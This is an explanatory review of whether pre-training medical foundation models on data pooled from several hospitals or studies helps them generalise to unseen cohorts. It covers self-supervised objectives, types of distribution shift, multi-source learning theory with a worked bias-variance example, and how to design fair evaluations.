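# Does pre-training on pooled clinical cohorts help medical models generalise?

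## What pooled pre-training is and how clinical cohorts differ

A medical foundation model is a neural network that learns general features from a large body of clinical data, such as X-rays, heart tracings or hospital records, and that developers can then adapt to many tasks. The data come from one or more cohorts, each of which is a set of patients and their data collected by one hospital, study or programme. Single-source pre-training uses one cohort, while pooled pre-training mixes several. The argument for pooling is that a model that has to work in many hospitals should learn from many hospitals. But cohorts also differ in ways unrelated to disease, and a network can learn those differences as easily as it learns medical features.

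Both pooled and single-hospital corpora are in use. For its chest X-ray experiments, *SemEnrich* (2026) uses ReXGradient-160K, a collection of 160,000 studies from 79 medical sites. It does not use CheXpert, which comes from Stanford Hospital alone, partly because a single hospital offers less diversity. Pools of health records are far larger. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models pre-trained on the histories of 118 million patients from a database that combines records from 310 health systems. All of those systems use software from one company, Epic, so the number of sites is only a rough guide to how varied a pool is.

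### Pre-training and adaptation

In pre-training, developers train a network on a large dataset, usually without labels. A label is the correct answer for a task, such as whether an eye has diabetic retinopathy or whether a patient died in hospital. Without labels, the network learns by solving an artificial exercise built from the data themselves, which teaches it features that are useful for other tasks. Developers then keep the encoder, a network that turns an input (one scan, one tracing, one patient's history) into a list of numbers called an embedding.

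In adaptation, researchers use a much smaller set of labelled examples to train a prediction head, a small model that maps embeddings to answers. Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) followed this scheme for electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*. They pre-trained encoders on unlabelled tracings, computed embeddings for each labelled cohort, and trained small networks on those embeddings to predict a patient's age and sex. They chose these targets because every cohort records them.

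The appeal for hospitals is largely economic. Expert labels are expensive, while routine care produces many unlabelled recordings. Few hospitals could build a good encoder alone. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) point out in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* that most researchers struggle to obtain records from more than a million patients. A hospital that uses an existing encoder needs only enough local data to adapt it. Guo and colleagues add that regulation may one day make access to a certified model a condition for using medical AI. These benefits depend on the encoder working for patients unlike those it was trained on.

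The two main ways to adapt an encoder are linear probing and fine-tuning. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a linear prediction head, in effect a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder itself on the labelled data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes linear probing as a diagnostic that takes little compute and shows how good the embeddings are before any task-specific change, but as too limited for some complex tasks. Khattak and colleagues take an approach in between, with a frozen encoder and a small nonlinear network as the head. The choice matters when comparing pre-training corpora. A linear head can use only the information that a weighted sum can extract from the pre-trained embeddings. Fine-tuning on plentiful labels can improve a mediocre encoder, and may therefore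 hide a real difference between two corpora.

Most studies in this field score their models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only how the model ranks patients, so halving every predicted probability would not change it.

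### Four ways to learn without labels

Pre-training objectives, the artificial tasks a model is trained on, fall into four main families. Each family rewards the model for something different, so the choice of objective may affect what the model learns from a mixed corpus.

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to match two versions of the same thing. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, the program takes a batch of N images and makes two altered views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two views of one image form a positive pair, and the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch serve as negatives. The loss for a positive pair is

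−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the network's outputs for the two views, the sum runs over the positive partner and all the negatives, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the closest matches count. Training pulls the pair together and pushes the negatives away. Any feature that tells them apart will do, and that is a weakness. Chen and colleagues suspected that crops of one photograph could be matched on colour alone, and distorted the colours to block the shortcut. In a pool of hospitals, the characteristic look of a scanner offers a similar shortcut whenever the negatives come from other scanners.

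Self-distillation does not need negative examples. In DINO, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), a student network and a teacher network with the same architecture receive different crops of an image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher gets only large crops while the student also gets small ones, which trains the student to infer the whole from a part. The teacher is not trained directly, and its weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks could match by giving the same output for every image, so Caron and colleagues "centre" and "sharpen" the teacher's outputs to prevent this.

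Masked reconstruction hides part of the input and trains the network to fill it in. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hides 75% of an image's patches and passes the visible quarter through an encoder. A small second network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels and is discarded after training. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. The hidden share is this high because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so a network could fill small gaps just by extending lines and textures. Because the target is the pixels themselves, the network also has to predict scanner noise and contrast.

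Next-event prediction suits health records. Waxler and colleagues write each patient's history as a chronological sequence of tokens, which stand for diagnoses, laboratory results, medication orders or the passage of time, and train a network to predict the next token. Such a model can supply embeddings like any other encoder. Comet instead generates many possible futures for a patient and uses the share that contain an event as the predicted probability, without a prediction head. Much depends on how developers turn records into tokens. *Representation Before Training* (2026) examines the handling of numeric values, timing and coding schemes, and notes that no later step can recover information lost at this stage.

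### What differs from one cohort to the next

Some differences between cohorts are acquisition differences, which come from how the data were recorded. The most familiar source is the device. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of a brain tumour model trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and then given to clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. Similarly, pathology laboratories differ in how they stain tissue. Devices can also vary within a cohort, since a single collection of electrocardiograms can come from several types of machine.

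Protocol also determines what gets recorded. Shuai, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *OSF* that home sleep studies often lack the brain signals that a sleep laboratory would record. Sensors can also come loose during the night. In health records, the coding system has a similar effect. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, used a record model pre-trained at Stanford at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, and had to translate the hospital's codes into the model's vocabulary. They found equivalents for 98% of the diagnosis codes but only 36% of the drug codes, so the encoder received no record of patients taking the unmatched drugs.

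Cohorts also differ in their patients. Guo and colleagues work with inpatients at a children's hospital in Toronto, where the median age is 7, and at a general hospital in Boston, where the median age is 56. Disease prevalence can also differ sharply between places that photograph the same organ. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the prevalence of diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, was 8.71% in images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and 1.4% in those from a community screening programme in Shanghai.

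Cohorts also differ in how their scans are labelled, which is easier to overlook. Castro and colleagues describe an international project in which centres use slightly different grading scales, or in which senior radiologists label the scans at one site and trainees at another. The same scan would then carry different labels depending on where it was read. They also point out that a model trained on hand-drawn tumour outlines learns to imitate how the annotators draw, which may not match the tumour's true edge.

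Cohorts usually differ in several of these ways at once. The London and Shanghai cohorts differ in prevalence, camera models, mean age (69 versus 47) and ethnic mix, and one is a hospital population while the other comes from screening. If an encoder did well on one and badly on the other, researchers could not tell from the scores alone which difference was responsible.

### Shifts in inputs, in label frequency and in the relation between them

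Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Its kinds can be described in terms of the input, X, and the label, Y. P(X) describes how often each sort of input occurs, P(Y) how common each label is, and P(Y | X) how likely a label is given an input. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions.

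In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The new hospital's images may look different, or its patients may be older, but a given image still implies the same probability of each diagnosis. Castro and colleagues note that even then, a model is not guaranteed to perform well on kinds of variation missing from its training data. In theory, pooling could help by widening the range of inputs that training covers.

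In label shift, P(Y) changes while the appearance of each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. Suppose that the London and Shanghai eye cohorts differed only in how common retinopathy is, and that a well-calibrated model trained in London gave an image a 50% chance of disease. The odds of disease before anyone looks at an image are about 6.7 times lower in Shanghai, so the correct figure there would be about 13%. The model's AUROC would stay the same, because it measures how well the model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, which depends only on how each group looks. The usual remedy is to reweight the model for the new prevalence, which doesn't require a new encoder.

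Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). The same input now has a different correct answer because diagnostic criteria, guidelines or outcome definitions have changed. Abdelsamea and colleagues call it the most severe kind of shift because the function the model learned is no longer correct. Castro and colleagues see little that can be done about inconsistent labelling other than recalibrating the labels or re-annotating some of the data.

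Real cases can be hard to assign to one of these types. Abdelsamea and colleagues list a further type, conditional shift, in which P(X | Y) changes because a disease looks different at the new site. Castro and colleagues would ask whether the disease takes a different form in those patients or the scanner renders the same anatomy differently. The cause matters because the remedy depends on it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) argue for identifying the type of a shift as well as detecting it for the same reason in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*.

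A corpus of unlabelled images carries information only about the distribution of inputs, P(X). Pooling images from more hospitals can prepare an encoder for unfamiliar inputs, but it provides no information about how common a disease is at a new site or how radiologists there grade it. Health records are an exception because diagnoses and outcomes are themselves events in the sequence, so a model trained to predict the next event also learns each hospital's disease rates and coding habits.

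### The question, and three ways to answer yes

Pooled pre-training means pre-training an encoder on several cohorts mixed together. It helps generalisation if that encoder predicts better on an unseen cohort than one pre-trained on a single cohort with the same method and adapted in the same way. An unseen cohort is one that contributed nothing to pre-training. Whether pooling helps may depend on where the labels for the prediction head come from. If they come from the unseen cohort, only the encoder has to transfer. Labels from elsewhere make the test harder because the head has to transfer too.

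Suppose the answer is yes. Say that the single-source encoder learned from a million scans from hospital A, that the pooled one learned from a million each from hospitals A, B and C, and that the pooled one does better at hospital D. There are three possible reasons, and they are different claims:

- **More data.** Three million scans beat one million, whatever their origin. Three million from A alone would have done as well.
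- **More variety.** Contact with several scanners and populations taught the encoder to rely on features that hold across them. A pool of one million scans, a third from each hospital, would then beat a million from A.
- **Resemblance to the target.** Hospital C happens to use the same scanner as D, or to treat similar patients. Without C the gain would mostly vanish, and without B it would hardly change.

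If the quantity of data matters most, a hospital group can keep collecting its own. If variety matters most, it should look for partners that differ from it and from each other. If resemblance matters most, it needs partners similar to the places where it means to use the model, and even a pool of fifty hospitals may not help at one that resembles none of them. These effects can also add up or work against each other, so a single comparison between a large pool and a small single source cannot separate them.

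Computer vision ran into the same problem with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web. CLIP is known for coping well with sketches and paintings as well as photographs, but this may partly reflect the many sketches and paintings on the web. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests one form of this explanation by deleting the training images that most resemble the test images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, argue that this test is incomplete because millions of other sketches and paintings stay in the training set, which they call domain contamination. To measure what CLIP learns without them, they built a training set of 57 million photographs with the sketches and paintings filtered out. In medicine, keeping the test hospital's own patients out of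 the pool is equivalent to deleting the near-copies. The pool would still have the equivalent of domain contamination if it included another hospital with the same scanner, the same protocol and much the same patients.

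## What theory says about mixing data sources

In learning theory, pooling cohorts involves a trade-off. Each cohort is called a source, and the setting where the model will be used is called the target. Adding more data makes the model's estimates less noisy, but data from sources that differ from the target bias those estimates.

### A worked example

The trade-off already appears when the thing to learn is a single average. Suppose hospital D wants to know the average of some measurement among its patients but has only readings from other hospitals. Readings at every hospital vary around the local average with a standard deviation of 1. Compared with D, the true average is 0.10 higher at hospital A, 0.30 higher at hospital B and 0.10 lower at hospital C. If D takes the plain mean of all the readings it can get, the expected squared error is

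(offset of the pool)² + 1/(number of readings)

The squared offset is the bias part of the error, and 1/(number of readings) is the variance, or chance error.

| Readings | Offset of the pool | Squared offset | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from A | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 100 from A, 100 from B | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 100 from A, 100 from C | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
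| 200 from A | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 50 from A, 50 from C | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 from A | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 10 from A, 10 from B | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

Adding 100 readings from B to 100 from A halves the variance but doubles the offset, so the error more than doubles. Adding C's readings instead cancels the offset, and the error falls to a quarter of its value with A alone. With only 10 readings per hospital, most of the error is due to chance, and adding B lowers the total from 0.11 to 0.09. Adding B lowers the error when each hospital supplies 16 readings or fewer, and raises it from 17 onwards.

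The table also separates the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data. Doubling the readings from A alone lowers the error from 0.020 to 0.015, while keeping the total at 100 and taking half from C lowers it to 0.010. In this example, adding 100 readings from the target, D, to A's 100 helps less than adding 100 from C. With D's readings, the pool would still be off by 0.05 and the error would be 0.0075. However, D could choose C for this reason only if it already knew the offsets.

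### The multi-source error bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a general result of this kind for classifiers. A learner receives labelled examples of one yes-or-no task from N sources. From a fixed class of classifiers, H, it picks the one with the lowest weighted error on those examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h\*) + 4 √[ (Σⱼ αⱼ²/βⱼ) · (2d log(2(m+1)) + log(4/δ)) / m ] + Σⱼ αⱼ (2λⱼ + d_HΔH(Dⱼ, D_T))

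These are the constants from the proof, which differ a little from those in the theorem as stated. The symbols mean the following:

- ε_T(h) is the error rate of a classifier h on the target. The learner picks ĥ, and h\* is the classifier in H that does best on the target.
- m is the total number of labelled examples, and βⱼ is the share that comes from source j.
- αⱼ is the weight that training gives to source j. The weights add up to 1.
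- d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails.
- Dⱼ and D_T are the distributions of inputs at source j and at the target.
- d_HΔH is a distance between distributions. For any two classifiers in H, one can compare how often they disagree with each other at the source and at the target. The distance is twice the largest such gap, so it runs from 0 to 2.
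- λⱼ is the lowest combined error that any one classifier can reach on source j and the target together. It is large when the two places label the same input differently, as in concept shift.

The square root is the sample-size term. If every example counts equally, then αⱼ equals βⱼ, the sum inside the root is 1, and the term shrinks roughly as √(d/m). The last sum is the weighted distance between the sources and the target, and more data from the same sources does not reduce it. Giving more weight to sources near the target reduces this distance, but weighting examples unevenly increases the sample-size term because it makes less use of the data from the other sources.

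This bound averages the distances one source at a time, so it doesn't capture the benefit of combining A with C. Ben-David and colleagues give another bound that uses the distance from the target to the mixture of sources, which can be smaller than the distance to any single source. This second bound is probably the best theoretical argument for variety as such, although it requires a single classifier that works well on both the mixture and the target.

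Researchers can approximate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurately the classifier separates them, the larger the distance. The distance includes only differences that could make two classifiers in H disagree. A change of scanner would not increase it if every classifier in H ignored the change, but a neural network is flexible enough to respond to almost anything in an image.

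Enough labelled data from the target can make source data useless. Ben-David and colleagues calculate that this takes about 3,130 labelled target examples in one setting modelled on their experiments, with d = 1,601 and a total divergence of 0.715. Beyond that point, the bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source completely, even if source data are unlimited.

In tests on Amazon product reviews, the bound and the measured error responded similarly to distance and to the amount of data. But the bound is useless for predicting the error itself. With book or DVD reviews as the source, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a source that raises it may still lower the error.

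### The data addition dilemma

A hospital that has used all its own records can enlarge its training set only with records from elsewhere, which may improve the model or make it worse. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) study this choice in *The Data Addition Dilemma*. In their model, the hospital uses everything from one source before turning to the next, as it would if each new partner required money and negotiation. If nᵢ of the first n records come from source i, that source makes up a share nᵢ/n of the training data. The training distribution therefore changes as the dataset grows, whereas the usual claims about the benefits of scale assume a fixed distribution.

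The formal argument uses f-divergences, a family of distance measures that includes the well-known Kullback–Leibler divergence. All of them are convex, which means that a mixture is never further from the test distribution than the weighted average of its parts. It is often nearer, by an amount that Shen and colleagues call c. They prove that adding source k leaves the training data at least as far from the test distribution as before whenever

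δ(Dₖ, D_test) ≥ δ(D_train, D_test) + c·n/nₖ

Here δ is the divergence, not the failure probability of the previous bound. D_train is the pool after the addition, n is its size and nₖ is the number of records from source k. To meet this condition, the new source has to be further away than the pool by a margin, because sources can partly cancel each other out, as A and C did. A bound similar to Ben-David and colleagues' then links greater divergence to a higher ceiling on test error. The lemma explains how extra data could do harm, but a higher ceiling does not prove that the error rises.

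The order of collection matters in this model. If records arrive from all sources in fixed proportions, the divergence stays the same as the sample grows, so adding records brings only the benefit of a larger sample. Shen and colleagues tested both orders on US census data by predicting income level in South Dakota. Adding 12,000 Californian records to 4,000 local ones reduced accuracy by 2.5% to 3.5% for four of five types of model. When the two states were mixed in a fixed ratio from the start, accuracy rose steadily as the sample grew from 4,000 to 16,000 records.

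The result also depended on the test population. Adding the Californian records raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 76.8% to 78.4% on people drawn from all the sources, but made the model worse for South Dakota. A developer who wants a model for many hospitals and a hospital that wants one for itself could reasonably make opposite choices about whether to add the records.

For the hospital experiments, Shen and colleagues trained models to predict death using eICU, a database of intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals. They chose 12 large hospitals and used 1,500 stays from each for training and 400 for testing. The effect of adding another hospital's stays to a hospital's own training data varied widely. With logistic regression, adding data from hospital 443 raised AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

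To predict which partner hospitals would help, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its average confidence as a measure of distance. This is close to the label-free approximation that Ben-David and colleagues use. Across all pairs, this distance correlated weakly (−0.30) with the change in AUROC when a model trained at one hospital was used at the other. Differences in age, sex, race and mortality rates had no significant correlation with that change. The distance measure also needs few records, since 50 gave almost the same ranking of hospital pairs as 2,000.

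At hospital 199, a model trained on local data alone had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding the three nearest hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding the three most distant lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture of all the hospitals left it at 0.842. Adding distant hospitals was less harmful to a recurrent neural network, and at hospital 443 even the three most distant improved it slightly. We would expect this from the bound, because a more flexible model has a larger d and so can gain more from extra data.

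The test sets are small for measuring differences of this size. Most of the hospitals have mortality rates of 5% to 10%, so a test set of 400 stays contains only about 20 to 40 deaths. The experiments also don't show whether pooling helps at an unseen cohort, because the test hospital's own stays were always part of the pool, and they cover only training with labels.

### Finding the right pool

If some pools help and others harm, the practical problem is to tell them apart. Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, work out how much it costs not to know. They start from an analyst who knows how far each source may be from the target. Up to a constant factor, the best error this analyst can guarantee is

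min over S of { dτ²/N_S + h_S² }

S is any pool that includes the target's own samples, N_S is the number of samples in it, and h_S is the largest offset of any source in it. d is the number of quantities to estimate, and τ² reflects how much individual readings vary. The formula is the variance plus squared bias from the worked example, minimised over all possible pools. It allows for the worst case, in which the offsets do not cancel.

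An analyst who does not know the offsets has to judge the sources by comparing them with the target's own data. With a single source, this adds almost no error. With two or more, Chakraborty and Maity prove that some extra error can be unavoidable. If each source has n samples, the target has n₀, and d quantities are being estimated, the error can exceed the informed analyst's by a factor of order n/(d·n₀), whenever that ratio is above 1. For 10 quantities, 100 local patients and two sources of 100,000 patients each, the ratio is 100. The analyst can measure very precisely how the two large sources differ from each other, but the local sample is too noisy to determine which is closer to the target. If the target cohort has supplied no data at all, the analyst has to choose using outside knowledge about scanners, protocols and patients.

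Hanneke and Xu (2026) reach a similar conclusion for classification in *When More Data Doesn't Help*. They show that no algorithm can always learn from the data alone how best to combine the sources, however many examples each source supplies, and even if the same classifier is best for all of them. But their proof requires the number of sources to grow exponentially with the number of examples per source, whereas a hospital network might have only a few dozen sources. Chakraborty and Maity's result is more relevant to medicine because it requires only two.

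Some theorists propose weighting the sources, or taking only part of each, rather than accepting or rejecting them whole. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Data Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, argue that using every sample can be suboptimal, and derive how many to take from each source. *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) proves that using every sample is always optimal if the sources are weighted correctly. The two results are compatible, since giving a source zero weight is the same as leaving it out. In the worked example with 10 readings per hospital, the best weight for B is one third, which lowers the error from 0.090 to 0.083. With 100 readings per hospital, the best weight for B is zero, if weights cannot be negative. Finding these weights still requires knowing the offsets.

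Distance between data sources may not always be harmful. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) analyses a form of linear regression in which samples from a shifted distribution can be more informative about the target than the same number of target samples. This happens when the shifted data contain more of the kinds of variation that are rare at the target and therefore slow to learn there. A medical equivalent might be a referral centre that sees many unusual cases. When the shifted data contain less of this variation, outside samples speed up learning only if they far outnumber the target samples, and a single measure of distance cannot distinguish this case from the first.

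### From labelled tasks to pre-training

The bounds above apply to a model trained on labels for one task and used without further training. Pre-training usually uses no task labels, so quantities such as λⱼ, the best combined error on a source and the target, are undefined until someone chooses a task. Adaptation then changes the pre-trained model before it is used. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) concludes that existing theory of this type is insufficient for analysing the error of pre-trained models.

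*Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development* (2026) adapts Ben-David and colleagues' bound to an encoder pre-trained on data from 43 countries, and predicts that adding more countries brings the sources closer to the target. This prediction needs an extra assumption, because in the original bound, adding a source can raise or lower the weighted distance between the sources and the target.

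Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, come closer to pre-training, because their models learn to generate data and need no task labels. They compare one model trained on K sources with K separate models, each trained on its own source. The ratio of the two error bounds is

√(1 − ((K − 1)/K)·β)

where β measures how similar the sources are, from 0 to 1. With ten sources and β = 0.8, the joint model's bound is about half that of the separate models. But the joint model also sees ten times as much data as each separate one, so this is not a size-matched comparison. The theory further assumes that the model knows which source each example comes from, and it measures error on those same sources, so it does not cover an unseen cohort.

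In *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, Alvandi and Rezaei (2025) allow the data to change after pre-training. They bound the error of a simple classifier that compares each embedding with the average embedding of each class. One term of the bound is a penalty for how far those averages move between the pre-training data and the new data, and it grows at most in proportion to the largest movement. The averages depend on the encoder, so nobody can calculate the penalties for a pooled corpus and a single-source corpus without first training an encoder on each. The theory also assumes that the two views in a positive pair share a class, and it does not cover an encoder that matches them by hospital.

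Doing well on the pre-training task does not guarantee useful features either. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that an encoder that outputs zero for every input makes all matching views agree perfectly. The analysis can connect pre-training error to error on a later task only under further conditions on how the source and target are related.

A different approach is to analyse features instead of data distributions. *Features are fate* (2024) proves, for a simplified type of network, that pre-training beats training from scratch when the pre-trained features represent the target task well enough, especially when labels are few. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, similarly find that the benefit depends on the amount of data for both tasks, how well the tasks align and how strongly the network learns features.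 The feature-based approach seems to fit clinical pooling better, because two hospitals' images can look very different and still require the same features. However, it does not yet show which mixture of hospitals would produce those features.

Adaptation can remove a bias from pre-training. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) includes a theorem about fine-tuning in which a model's weights can move only a limited distance from their pre-trained values. If that limit is large enough for the distribution shift, the bias disappears. Otherwise, some of it can remain. Linear probing is the extreme case because the encoder's weights are fixed. The amount of labelled data also matters. *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2026) argues that enough fine-tuning data can make up for poorly matched pre-training.

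However, a network that is free to change during fine-tuning may not do so. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a chest X-ray model in which one component had learned to read the text annotations in the corner of the image. After the whole network was fine-tuned, the component still read them on 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before. The labels did not penalise this, because the annotations were correlated with each institution's disease rates. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports a milder case. Models pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, learned a bias about where objects appear and carried it into later tasks, but after fine-tuning they were slightly less biased than models trained from scratch. Whether a bias survives probably depends on whether the new labels penalise it.

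One medical benchmark suggests that the trade-off between quantity and distance also applies to label-free pre-training. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024), pooling three sets of abdominal scans showing the organs from different angles gave better results than pre-training on each set alone. Pooling abdominal scans with chest X-rays and pathology slides did not significantly improve results and sometimes made them worse. But the pools were larger than the single sets, and an X-ray differs from a pathology slide much more than one hospital's X-rays differ from another's.

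Language model developers face the same problem with web pages, books and code, and mostly solve it by experiment. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes methods that train small proxy models on different mixtures and use the results to choose the mixture for the large model. One of these methods, DoGE, scores each source by whether a training step on it would also reduce the model's loss on the target. A hospital group could score its cohorts this way for a site that can share some data, but not for a site it has no data from.

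## How generalisation to an unseen cohort is tested

An experiment can use a cohort's data for pre-training, its labels to train the prediction head, and its patients as test cases. The cohort that supplies the test patients is the target, and what a score measures depends on whether the target was also used for pre-training or for training the head. If it was used for both, the score measures performance on new patients from a hospital whose data the model has already seen. Every other combination tests some form of transfer.

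| Design | Target in pre-training? | Source of the head's labels | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | No | The target | The encoder's features are useful in an unfamiliar cohort, given local labels |
| (b) | Yes | Another cohort | A head trained elsewhere works on a cohort whose unlabelled data the encoder has seen |
| (c) | No | Another cohort | The finished model works at a hospital that is new to both encoder and head |

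Researchers call all three "out-of-distribution" tests. Shuai and colleagues use the term for sleep cohorts that they excluded from pre-training but whose labels they used to train the head, as in (a). Khattak and colleagues use it for four electrocardiogram cohorts, two that were in the pre-training pool, as in (b), and two that were not, as in (c). Only (c) resembles installing a finished model at a new hospital. Design (a) fits a hospital that can label some of its own records, and (b) fits one that has no labels but contributes data for pre-training a shared encoder.

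Design (b) makes it hard to judge pooled pre-training because the pooled encoder has been trained on the target's data, unlike a single-source encoder from elsewhere. If the pooled encoder performs better, that exposure may be the only reason. A worse result is more informative because it occurs despite this advantage.

Labels from the target dataset can account for much of a score in design (a). In *NeuroAtlas*, Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026) tested frozen encoders on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. They trained linear heads to detect seizures, first with labels from the target dataset and then with labels from other datasets only. Without the target dataset's labels, every encoder lost between a quarter and nearly half of its score, which combines the share of seizures found with the rate of false alarms. None then matched a network with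 random weights whose head had been trained on the target dataset's labels.

### Why scores from different cohorts are not comparable

Comparing a model's score in the cohort it was trained on with its score in another can mislead as a test of generalisation, because the same task can be easier in one cohort than in the other. When Khattak and colleagues predicted age from electrocardiograms, every encoder did best in UK Biobank, a British study of volunteers. The middle half of its participants span 12 years of age, compared with 26 years at a Boston hospital. If ages followed a bell curve, guessing the average age for everyone would give a typical error of about 7 years in UK Biobank and 16 in Boston. One of the pooled encoders had errors of 5.8 years in UK Biobank and 7.9 in Boston, so it improved on guessing far more in Boston.

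A model's score also depends on how healthy the test cohort is. Khattak and colleagues note that models tend to do better on the normal tracings typical of healthy people. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers to recognise heart conditions in five cohorts, one of them from Shandong Provincial Hospital in China. Classifiers from each of the other four cohorts got their best outside scores on the Shandong cohort, and a few scored higher there than their developers would have predicted from tests on their own cohorts. This may be because about 60% of the Shandong tracings are normal.

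The sound way to test generalisation is to compare encoders on the same test patients, ideally with the same division into training and test sets, because a rise or fall in one encoder's score between its home cohort and an outside cohort is not a clean measure of how well it generalises. For pooling, this means subtracting the single-source encoder's score from the pooled encoder's score on each target before comparing the differences across targets.

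### Controls for a fair comparison

The two corpora should be the same size, so that the effect of variety is not confused with the effect of quantity. They should also include the same number of patients, since repeat scans of one person probably add less variety than scans of different people. Both encoders also need the same number of training steps (updates to the network's weights). If each encoder passes through its data 100 times and one has three times as much data, it also gets three times as many updates. Fixing the number of steps instead makes the smaller corpus repeat more often. Using corpora and batches of equal size avoids both problems.

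The result also depends on which single source the pool is compared with. If a pool of hospitals A, B and C beats A alone, A may be a poor source, and B alone might have beaten the pool. The comparison should therefore include an encoder pre-trained on each hospital alone. Comparing the pooled encoder with the average of these shows whether pooling beats picking a hospital at random. Comparing it with the best of them is a harder test, although a developer would not know in advance which hospital was best.

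The held-out cohort should rotate too. In leave-one-cohort-out testing, researchers set aside each cohort in turn, train on the rest and test on the one they set aside. Leinonen and colleagues checked how well this predicts performance at a new hospital. For each of their five cohorts, they used the other four to estimate how well a classifier would perform on it, then compared the estimate with the actual score. Ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles patients from the four cohorts into random groups, overestimated AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the type of model. Leaving out one of the four cohorts at a time gave average errors between −0.03 and 0.004.

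Individual estimates could still be far off. The standard deviation of the error was between 0.03 and 0.14, and for three of the four model types it was larger than with ordinary cross-validation. In theory, the method should also slightly underestimate performance, because each trial model is trained on one cohort fewer than the final model. Correcting this requires data from new cohorts rather than more random splits.

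Leaving out each cohort in turn during pre-training takes a lot of compute because researchers have to pre-train a new pooled encoder each time. Kontras and colleagues rotated only the datasets that supplied labels for the head. This takes much less compute, but the encoder's training data stay the same throughout.

Bertram, Ophey and colleagues (2026), in *ActiTect*, trained models on labelled wrist-movement data to recognise REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams. A model trained only on a German cohort had an AUROC of 0.84 in an Oxford cohort and 0.97 in a Danish one. Adding the Danish cohort to the training data gave 0.85 in the Oxford cohort, and adding the Oxford cohort instead gave 0.97 in the Danish one, so pooling made almost no difference.

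The Danish result is weak evidence either way. It rests on 23 recordings from patients and six from healthy people. These form only 138 patient-healthy pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes the AUROC by 0.007. The reported 95% confidence interval of ±0.002 is too narrow for such a small sample. The healthy Danes were also about 14 years younger than the patients on average, which may have made the task easier. All three cohorts were recorded with the same device and settings, so the rotation did little to test generalisation across acquisition differences.

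Pre-training also involves chance, so two runs on the same corpus produce different encoders. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) measured this by finding the images with the most similar embeddings to each chest X-ray. Encoders trained without diagnostic labels shared 41% to 80% of these neighbours when they differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. With one contrastive method, a new seed changed the neighbours more than a different set of patients from the same hospital did.

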